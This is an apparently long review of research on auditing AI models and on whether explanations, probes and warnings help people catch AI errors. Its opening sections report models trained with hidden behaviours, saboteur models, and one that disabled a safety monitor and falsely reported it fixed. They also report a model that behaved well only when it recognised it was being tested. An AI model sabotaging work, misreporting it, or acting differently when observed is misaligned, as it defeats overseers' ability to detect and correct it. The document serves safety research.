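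A similar tool exposed a model that gave excessive praise only to Anthropic researchers. The tool prompted the model to write what a user might say next, and the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. When the agent sent those messages back, the model replied effusively, which revealed the trigger without an explanation of the mechanism.

Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, those trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, but they helped with some models that opposed AI regulation, where the agent never found the behaviour through conversation alone. The features most active on 50 general prompts included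 several about regulation and AI governance. These suggested a topic to the agent, which then confirmed the behaviour with targeted questions. The list of features was useful even though it was neither a complete nor a causal explanation of the behaviour.

Useful evidence often didn't lead to a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour, then compared this with the agent's results. They give several reasons for the gap:

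- The agent often used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.
- It followed false leads, because some tools produced signs of misconduct that wasn't there, and lists of features included many irrelevant ones.
- Sometimes it saw the planted behaviour but dismissed it as a harmless quirk.

A more complete explanation would not necessarily solve these problems. A longer list of features gives an investigator more to sort through, and someone still has to judge which behaviours matter. A developer who checks only whether a tool's output contains the answer will probably overestimate how much the tool helps an investigator.

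### A blind search for saboteurs

Human judgement made a large difference in a smaller trial at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or damaging code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and coding tasks, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

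The auditor classified all five correctly and estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company. In one transcript, a user asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty results, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and an overall report. All five models misbehaved somewhat, so the averages for the two subtler saboteurs didn't stand out. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. A committee that received only the agent's report would have approved both models.

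The auditor knew to look for sabotage, and the researchers had not trained the models to hide it. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence, because an audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. The auditor also missed some evidence. One saboteur, given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed" outside the usual chat format, had continued by stating its plan to sabotage Anthropic.

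### Faults that nobody planted

A high score on planted faults is weak evidence that a tool will find faults of another kind. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of models trained on documents when the training against confession was weaker, and in 82.6% when it was stronger. The four groups of models are equal in size, so the tool's overall rate of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The researchers had planted the same 14 behaviours in both kinds of model, and only the method of planting them differed.

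A real fault may come from neither method. Ordinary training might produce a vague tendency that appears in many forms, or one that appears only in a situation no tester has imagined. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

Failure in such a trial is more informative than success. An audit that misses an openly hostile model is unlikely to catch one that hides its hostility, so a committee can reject it. If the audit succeeds, the committee still has the difficult task of showing that a model has no undetected faults. This limits how well such trials can test the claim that researchers must look inside models to find their worst faults. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for important failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and trials with planted faults can answer only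 part of that question.

In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic dealt with a fault that nobody had planted. Before releasing the model, the company ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The tests were therefore measuring how the model behaved when it believed it was being observed.

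Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. To find a direction for steering, researchers typically compare the model's activity on two contrasting sets of prompts, then add or subtract the difference. Anthropic's team subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

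The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test or why it misbehaved when it didn't recognise one. Sparse autoencoders, which describe the model's activity in more detail, did no better than this simpler method. This is good evidence that a very incomplete understanding can save a committee from a serious mistake, in this case accepting the 0% at face value.

The 8% figure is less certain. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. Steering can also cause strange behaviour. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty sometimes made them look misaligned when they weren't, and reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. Researchers can check for such side effects by subtracting random directions of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour increases as much. The 8% rate also applies only to Anthropic's tests,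 which are not a representative sample of what users ask.

Even here, the researchers had to suspect test awareness before they could suppress it. If the model had behaved well in tests for some other reason, subtracting that direction might have changed nothing. To repair the model, developers would still need to find out which part of its training had produced the behaviour, or try changes and test again.

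### Probes as warnings

When auditors know what they are looking for, they can train a probe to detect it. Probes need so little computation that they can run on every output, and Google DeepMind uses them on its Gemini models. Researchers had hoped that probes would work better on the features of a sparse autoencoder than on raw internal activity. If each feature represents one concept, a probe should be able to use the relevant concept rather than coincidences in its training data, which should make it more accurate under distribution shift.

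Google DeepMind's tests, described earlier, mostly contradicted this prediction. The team therefore advises researchers who know what they are looking for to build a dataset for studying it instead of relying on sparse autoencoders. The result counts against the idea that a warning becomes more reliable when people can understand the features it is based on.

A probe can also detect things that are missing from the model's answers. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on five language models that read computer code. The training data were pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, covering four types of flaw. The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which programmers had fixed by changing a single function. The probes gave the vulnerable function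 a higher risk score than its repaired version in 61% to 67% of pairs, depending on the model.

Wiryadi also asked each model for a written verdict on both functions. The model was right about both in only 1% to 13% of pairs. It would be easy to conclude that the probe is several times as good, but the two percentages measure different things. The probe only had to rank two functions, whereas the model had to classify each one correctly. Suppose the probe gives the vulnerable function a score of 0.81 and the repaired one 0.79. It has ranked the pair correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag both, which is what a model does when it answers "vulnerable" twice. Random guessing also gives different results on the two measures:

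| Measure | Result | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Probe ranks the vulnerable function higher | 61–67% | 50% |
| Model's probability of answering "yes" ranks it higher, after the model has reasoned | 45–58% | 50% |
| Model's written verdict is right about both functions | 1–13% | 25% |

The middle row is a fairer comparison because Wiryadi read the probability that the model assigned to "yes, vulnerable" instead of its written answer, which allows a ranking. The probe still did better on all five models, but with this prompt the difference was statistically significant on only one. The probe's advantage was clearer when the model answered without reasoning first. The written verdicts scored below random guessing because the models gave the same answer for both functions in 72% to 97% of cases.

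Ranking a function against its own repair also differs from issuing a warning, because a reviewer checking new code has no repaired version to compare and needs a threshold for flagging functions. Wiryadi tested a threshold only on types of flaw that appeared in the training data, where the probes classified 72% to 77% of functions correctly. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 75% of vulnerable functions and 75% of safe ones, and 50 of 1,000 new functions are vulnerable. It would flag about 38 vulnerable functions and 238 safe ones, so only about one in seven flagged functions would be vulnerable. The results suggest that a probe can detect something about unfamiliar flaws, but they don't establish that it can usefully warn a reviewer. In preliminary runs on flaws that mostly occur in the languages C and C++, the probes did no better than chance.

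In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) use probes to warn about AI agents before they act. Both work at the bank Barclays, where an agent might download market data or place a trade. At each step, one probe estimates whether the agent needs an external tool, and another rates the next action as low, medium or high risk. An overseer could then allow, review or block the action. The researchers trained the probes on records of agents' work and applied them to two openly available models.

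Tatsat and Shater faced the same choice between raw activity and sparse-autoencoder features. A probe on raw activity was more accurate at predicting which actions to check, but they preferred the features because a bank has to investigate its warnings as well as act on them. If a warning comes with a list of active features, such as ones related to credentials or outbound messages, developers can use it to start diagnosing the fault.

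The risk ratings are little help in spotting mistakes. The researchers based the labels on keywords for types of action, so looking something up usually counts as low risk and sending a message outside the company as high risk. An email would get the same label whether it went to the right client or the wrong one. The probe can help decide which actions need approval, but the person who approves them has to notice a wrong address.

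Tatsat and Shater also tested whether the listed features drove the warnings. They set the most important ones to zero and reran the probe, so that a large change in its output would show that it had relied on them. But they did not change the agent's computation, so the features can explain why the probe issued a warning without explaining why the agent chose the action. A developer who wants to repair the agent would have to change the features while it is running and see whether it acts differently.

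## Experiments in which people are given explanations

An auditor can spend hours or days examining one model, but a loan officer has only a few minutes for each file and may know nothing about machine learning. Many experiments have put people in roughly the officer's position, accepting or overriding one AI decision at a time. Nearly all of the evidence below concerns that task, although an early study of a music recommender is more about repairing a system.

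### How the experiments work

In the usual design, people make decisions alone, then with AI advice, and then with both the advice and an explanation of it. The change between the last two steps measures what the explanation adds. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical research, describes a typical study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of the parts of the scan that influenced the prediction. The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Other researchers give each kind of help to a different group of people, so that practice or memory of a case can't affect the comparison.

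Average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether people are catching errors. Suppose the bank's model gets 950 of 1,000 loan decisions right, and the bank adds explanations to the officers' screens:

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, out of 950 | 855 | 912 |
| Wrong decisions overridden, out of 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 1,000 | 875 | 922 |

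With explanations, the officers' accuracy rises from 87.5% to 92.2%, but they catch half as many of the model's errors. Their accuracy rises only because they agree with the model more often and the model is usually right. They would be 95% accurate if they approved every decision without opening a file. If the bank employs officers to catch the model's mistakes, the explanations have made its oversight worse.

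Researchers need to report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. If one rate rises and the other falls by a similar amount, people have become more or less trusting, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

### Understanding a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately to see how each affects people's understanding. They built a program that recommended songs in two stages. It first found the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose tastes were most like the participant's and picked artists those listeners liked. It then used 100 decision trees, which sort songs by features such as tempo and loudness, to choose among those artists' songs. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs and told a researcher why they thought the program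 had chosen each one.

The participants received explanations on paper. To make an explanation less sound, the researchers described one tree, or a single rule about one feature, in place of the 100 trees. To make it less complete, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out the program's certainty and an overview of how its parts fitted together. One group's explanations were high in both qualities, a second group's were medium in both, a third group's were sound but incomplete, and a fourth group's were complete but unsound.

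The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements about the program from correct ones. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the fullest explanations, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to do best, because the fullest ones might overwhelm people. People with sound but incomplete explanations were also among the lowest scorers. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

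The three participants who trusted their explanations least all had complete but unsound ones. One of them couldn't understand why the program kept returning to loudness and ignoring everything else. But participants could not identify what was wrong with an explanation. They rated its soundness and completeness almost the same, with an average difference of 1.5 on a 21-point scale. Every participant also assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs.

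Each group had only four or five people, so a larger study could easily produce a different ranking. Even the fullest explanation was incomplete, because it showed only a sample of the 100 trees.

Understanding a recommender is also different from catching its errors. The researchers asked participants why the program had chosen a song, not whether the choice was a mistake. Listeners can judge a choice by hearing the song, but a loan officer has no similar test. An officer might understand how the model weighs income and savings and still not know whether a particular applicant would repay. The results are more relevant to repairing a system, which is what interested the researchers. They had found earlier that people who came to understand a recommender better were also better at controlling it.

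### Clinicians and biased advice

A much larger trial, published in 2023, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Without a model's advice, they were right about 73% of the time. They then received advice from a reasonably accurate model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps of the X-rays.

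| Change in accuracy from working alone, in percentage points | Advice only | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points when it came without explanations and by 9.1 points when it came with heat maps, so the heat maps seem to have prevented about a fifth of the damage. But the difference, 2.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures, has a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore provides no good evidence that heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

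The result is striking because the heat maps for the biased model clearly highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But the maps showed only which parts of the image the model had relied on. To identify the fault, a clinician had to notice the bones, remember that bone density falls with age, and work out that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Jabbour's account of the result is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

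Each clinician saw only three cases with biased advice. A committee that looked through several hundred of the same heat maps before approving the model would have a better chance of noticing that it kept responding to bones. The trial didn't test this, so its result shouldn't count against using heat maps to decide whether to approve a model.

### Explanations that highlight gender

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) gave everyone the same AI recommendations and changed only the explanations, whereas the explanations in the clinicians' trial came from models that gave different advice. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. When the AI was wrong, it tended to follow stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers and male schoolteachers as professors.

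One group saw explanations from a model that relied on gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Another saw explanations from a model that relied on words relevant to the job, such as "research". A third group saw no explanations. Both sets of explanations highlighted the words that LIME, the method described at the start, identified as most influential.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither kind of explanation made people more likely to override wrong advice than right advice. But people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more recommendations that matched a stereotype, whether or not they were correct, for instance by changing a woman's label from teacher to professor. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that their overall override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher than that of people who saw job-related words.

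As a result, the gap between men's and women's error rates narrowed when the explanations highlighted gender and widened when they highlighted job-related words. The gap can narrow without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. Suppose loan officers suspect sexism and reverse ten refusals of women, five of which were wrong and five right. They correct five errors but also give five women loans they can't repay. Women's rate of wrongful refusal is now closer to men's, but the total number of errors is the same.

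Because the recommendations were identical, people must have been reacting to whether the highlighted words seemed like an acceptable basis for a decision. That concern is reasonable, since an applicant may object to the use of gender even when the decision is accurate. But judging a model by those words is a poor way to find errors, because a model can treat women unfairly without using any obviously gendered word. In this experiment, the reassuring explanations made stereotyped errors more common.

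*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result from an evaluation of parole decisions, in which explanations about fairness made the decisions fairer.

### Showing where the advice comes from

Another way to explain an AI's advice is to show a separate verdict for each source of data behind it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant looked at 16 online advertisements and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, gave an overall verdict based on the photographs and technical details together, and a separate verdict based on each alone.

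The participants were in four groups of 60. One group saw only the overall verdict, and the others also saw the separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the overall verdict was right exactly 75% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
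| Verdict with separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by about five points with the fuller display, but people overrode less of the wrong advice. At the same rates of acceptance and overriding, the fuller display would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time. Someone who accepted all the advice in the actual experiment would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

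Averaged over both kinds of display, the written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice by a similar amount, but they also reduced overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant drop.

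Mishra and colleagues had expected the separate verdicts to be most useful when they conflicted, because a conflict might prompt people to look more closely at the car, but showing a conflict had no effect on decisions. When the photographs and the details led to the same verdict, people became more willing to accept it, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the sources agreed. This reaction was understandable, because agreement between two sources is often good evidence outside the laboratory.

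### More confidence without more accuracy

Explanations can also change how sure people feel. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to choose the missing panel in grids of shapes. The students answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few lines of text from a language model.

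| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, though their confidence did not rise. Reading the explanation made them slightly more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were right about a third of the time both before and after the explanation. A study with 27 people could miss a modest effect on accuracy. Still, an overseer who becomes more confident but no more accurate may be less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A developer who asks users whether explanations help would probably get an overly favourable answer.

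Cohen and colleagues then tested 100 students on harder puzzles, with 20 students in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students working alone got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Neither explanations nor heat maps significantly improved on showing the AI's answer alone. Students with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. That was the lowest correction rate of any group, although the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

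### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments with different tasks, participants and AI systems. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Combinations did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when advice about it is wrong.

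In *AutoAnalysis*, a later analysis covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for studies and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on far fewer results, because most experiments didn't measure how well the AI did alone.

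Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. This is evidence in favour of explanations, but the comparison is between different experiments, so the ones with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and warn that their agents may have made mistakes. A gain over people alone can also come entirely from people accepting more of the AI's advice when that advice is usually right, as it did for the bank's officers. Vaccaro and colleagues report no association between explanations and whether the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone.

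The more relevant comparison is between advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most of the studies.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Some experiments did find clear benefits. To account for them, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

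The main example is a maze. The AI states whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a route, the person can trace it with a finger and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person accepts the answer if the route works and spends time on the maze only if it doesn't. Together, the person and the AI can then do better than either could alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. This check works better for some answers than for others, because a highlighted route that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists.

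An explanation of this kind needn't be complete or even describe how the AI reached its answer. A person could check the route just as easily if the AI had guessed it or found it by a strange method. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to checking a decision. They accept that an explanation of the AI's reasoning may still help developers debug a model or predict how well it will generalise.

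Fok and Weld support the thesis with a table of 29 earlier comparisons. In five of these, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and the team beat both in only three. In those three, advice with a confidence score but no explanation also beat both. The pattern is impressive, but five cases are few, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public.

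Most of the experiments above fit the thesis. People can't use a heat map to verify that a patient has pneumonia, or highlighted words to verify that someone is a professor. Fok and Weld allow that an explanation may sometimes expose reasoning so obviously wrong that people disregard the advice. The heat maps that highlighted bones could have exposed such reasoning to the clinicians, but they provided little protection. Evidence of a model's bad reasoning may therefore need to be very easy to recognise before it helps anyone.

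The visual puzzles are harder for the thesis to explain, because the explanations didn't help even though a written rule for a grid of shapes can in principle be checked against the panels. One possible reason is the effort of translating words into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may have placed extra demands on the students. The thesis is consistent with this result if what matters is how much effort checking takes, and not just whether checking is possible.

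The same researchers provide a more direct test with questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. These questions ask people to reason about a short passage of text. Eighty students answered ten questions each, with an AI that was right about six of them. Three of the four groups are relevant here:

| What students saw | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
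|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and an explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and an explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. The other experiments did not find this improvement in judgement. The group's accuracy was 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%, but students still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. Each group had only 20 students and the set had only four wrong answers, so the result may depend on those particular questions. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear how much better the students did than they would have alone.

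The result seems to conflict with Fok and Weld's table, which classes explanations for questions of this sort as not verifiable. The expert explanations in the new experiment came from one of the studies in that table, and they did much worse than ChatGPT-5's. Whether people can verify an answer may therefore depend on how someone writes the explanation as well as on the task. A student can compare each step of a clear argument with the passage and may notice one that doesn't follow. Fok and Weld allow for this, because they describe verifiability as a matter of degree that varies with the person, the task and the explanation.

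However, the thesis becomes circular if researchers call an explanation verifiable only after it has helped, because no result could then count against it. Researchers could test it better by measuring how quickly and accurately people can check each explanation, predicting from this which ones will improve decisions, and then running the experiment with different people.

No explanation can let the loan officer verify that an applicant would have repaid, but some explanations would make the facts behind a refusal easy to check. In the earlier example, a partner firm sends monthly incomes where the model expects annual ones. If the screen lists an annual income of £2,500 as the main reason for refusal, an officer with the applicant's payslip can see the mistake at once. This works even if nobody anticipated the failure and the explanation leaves out almost everything else about the model.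 Such an explanation would not help with an error that left all the listed facts correct.

### How much the explanations left out

Most of the explanations in these experiments were partial, so the results don't show what a complete explanation would do. The clinicians saw which areas of an X-ray mattered to the model's output but not what the model inferred from them. The people who read biographies saw a few influential words. The car buyers and students saw short justifications that a language model generated for its answers, and such a justification may not describe the computation that produced it. Only the small study of the music recommender varied how complete the explanations were.

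A complete explanation of the biased pneumonia model would have shown that it was responding to age. Clinicians who knew this might well have rejected its advice. But they would have needed only that one fact, in words they could understand, and might have missed it in a long explanation. To tell them, someone would first have had to find the fault, perhaps using a much fuller explanation than any clinician would read.

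Some indirect evidence comes from models simple enough for people to read in full, whose explanations can be both sound and complete. If people failed to catch errors mainly because explanations were partial or inaccurate, they should make better decisions with readable models than with opaque models and post-hoc explanations. Fok and Weld cite two studies that found no significant difference. This suggests that a complete explanation isn't enough to help people check individual decisions, though two studies of simple models aren't conclusive.

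## Experiments in which people are given warnings

A loan officer can act on a file marked "check this one" without understanding the bank's model. But the officer may ignore the mark, or may read the marked files closely and accept the model's other decisions with little checking, including wrong refusals that the warning system missed. An experiment with warnings should therefore establish whether people checked the marked cases and whether they still caught errors in the unmarked ones. Most of the evidence below concerns checking a single output, such as an answer, a prediction or a short piece of code.

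### Warnings on every answer

The simplest warning is a standing reminder that the AI can be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one with 400 people, who each answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time on the LSAT questions. One group saw the advice alone, and each of the other three saw it in a different form:

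- with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know enough about the person's situation;
- with the words the model was less sure of highlighted in red or pink;
- without the answer itself, so that people had to work out which answer the advice supported.

The researchers looked only at cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. They divided the acceptance rate for good advice by the acceptance rate for bad advice, so a higher ratio is better. The ratio can rise even if people merely become more suspicious of all advice. If acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for both, from 60% to 40% for good advice and from 40% to 20% for bad advice, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.

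On the LSAT questions, all three changes made people less likely to accept wrong advice. With the highlights and the missing answers, people also tended to accept less of the right advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. People who saw it also accepted more of the right advice, so it didn't just make them more suspicious of all advice. On the jars, none of the changes improved the ratio.

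The reminder's success is surprising, because the reminder appeared on good and bad advice alike. It misses no errors but raises a false alarm on every right answer. It can't show people which advice to doubt, so any benefit must come from people thinking harder about all the advice. The benefit may not last or appear elsewhere. The result depends on two questions, and the reminder did not significantly increase the number of correct final answers. Each person also saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who saw it every day might learn to ignore it.

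*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this experiment and others, and describes it as the most direct evidence that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior". The experiment doesn't support that description well. Bo and colleagues measured whether people took the advice, not whether they were aware that it might be wrong, and behaviour did change, since people accepted wrong advice less often. Their ability to tell good advice from bad mostly did not improve. In the review's table, only two of 18 studies examine scepticism separately from reliance, and this is not one of them.

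Two other experiments in the review fit the conclusion better. Spearing and colleagues warned people in advance about AI as a source of information. People's general trust in AI fell, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them about as much as before. Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it did not change how much diagnostic advice they took. This is a weak test of warnings in general, because the students had probably seen the notice many times and it did not identify which diagnosis to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in warnings that direct people to the content most likely to be wrong.

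### Highlights in computer code

Highlighting is one way to direct people to likely errors. Bo and colleagues based their highlights on the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word), with pink for probabilities below about 61% and red for those below about 37%. Of the three changes, these highlights had the least effect on reliance, and people thought less of the advice when they saw them.

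An earlier experiment with programmers suggests a reason. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 employees of a technology company to correct Python code written by Codex, an OpenAI model. Everyone did three tasks, each with a ten-minute limit: one without highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find these last tokens, the researchers had earlier watched six people correct each piece of code and marked whatever at least four of them edited, a method they called an edit model. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

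| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-model highlights than with highlights on improbable tokens, and they added significantly less code than they did with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

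Improbable tokens are often correct. When a model names a new variable, for example, many names would work, so each has a low probability. The model can also give a high probability to a wrong token. In these tasks, the highlights on improbable tokens often fell on correct code, such as the word that begins a function, and missed obvious errors. One programmer treated the highlights as noise and ignored them.

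Programmers paid attention to the edit-model highlights. Of the tokens that the edit model would have marked, 53.5% survived unchanged without highlights, compared with 35.3% with them. Highlighting improbable tokens made little difference to their survival (76.8% without highlights and 73.9% with them). People therefore don't follow highlights automatically, but seem to follow them when the marked code looks like it might be wrong.

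It is harder to tell whether the highlights made programmers neglect the rest of the code. With the edit-model highlights, programmers kept 87.1% of the unmarked tokens. Without highlights, they kept about the same share of those tokens, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. Programmers therefore seem to have edited marked code more without editing unmarked code less. However, most of the unmarked code was correct, so edits to it are a poor measure of how many unmarked errors people caught.

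In a more direct test, programmers had to correct a function that writes a number in base 7. Codex's code added an extra zero to every result and did not handle one special case. The edit model marked the zero. Deleting it made the code pass all the tests the researchers provided, but the code still gave a wrong result in the special case. Highlights can only mark existing code, so they could not show this omission.

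| | Submitted code with the omission | Average time before they did so |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 2 of 11 people | 7.5 minutes |
| Improbable tokens | 3 of 10 people | 9.1 minutes |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 3 of 9 people | 6.8 minutes |

The omission was about as common in all three conditions, but people who made it with edit-model highlights submitted their code soonest. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these participants may have relied too much on the highlights, but call the evidence inconclusive. The study had so few people that it might not have detected even a considerable increase in omissions caused by the highlights. The tests may also have misled people, since anyone who deleted the zero and saw every test pass had good reason to think the work was finished.

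In the interviews, several programmers said they had taken the absence of a highlight to mean that the code was correct. An overseer who does the same assumes that everything the warning system leaves unmarked is correct, although its designers may have built it to catch only some kinds of error. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlights may simply shift misplaced trust from the code to the highlights.

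Programmers also wanted reasons for the highlights. One programmer could see that a highlighted word was doubtful but not whether to delete it, add something or rewrite the line. On a scale from 1 to 7, programmers rated the edit-model highlights only 3.9 for usefulness, compared with 2.9 for the highlights on improbable tokens. A highlight can be enough for someone who recognises the error on sight, as many of these programmers could with a misspelt function name, but it helps less with an error in the program's logic.

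The edit model in this experiment was close to ideal, because the researchers built it from corrections to the same three pieces of code. A company would have to train one on records of how its customers edit code and hope that it worked on new programs. Those records contain only the errors that people noticed. If programmers usually miss some kind of security flaw, the edit model will learn that code with that flaw needs no changes, and will fail to mark the errors that people are least likely to find on their own.

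### Where a model tends to go wrong

Another kind of warning uses the model's own record of mistakes. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when another model would be wrong. To do the same for the loan model, an analyst would:

1. Run the model on past applications with known outcomes and label each of its decisions right or wrong.
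2. Find the question that best separates the wrong decisions from the right ones, such as whether the applicant is self-employed.
3. Split the applications by the answer, and look for the next best question within each group.
4. Stop when further questions no longer help, and record the share of right decisions in each final group.

For a new applicant, the analyst follows the questions to one of the final groups and reports how often the model was right about that group. Suppose it was right about only 60% of self-employed applicants under 25 with no savings. A loan officer learns more from this than from a bare warning, because it gives a reason to doubt the decision. But it doesn't explain the decision, since it leaves out how the model got from the application to the refusal. The tree describes where the model errs, although Behzad and colleagues write that it explains why. Self-employment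 may be common among the people the model misjudges without causing the errors.

Such a description could also help with the overseer's other tasks. A risk committee could bar the model from being used for decisions on young self-employed applicants, and developers could check that group first when looking for a fault. A tree can find groups that nobody suspected, but only if the errors appear in the past cases and depend on information the tree can use.

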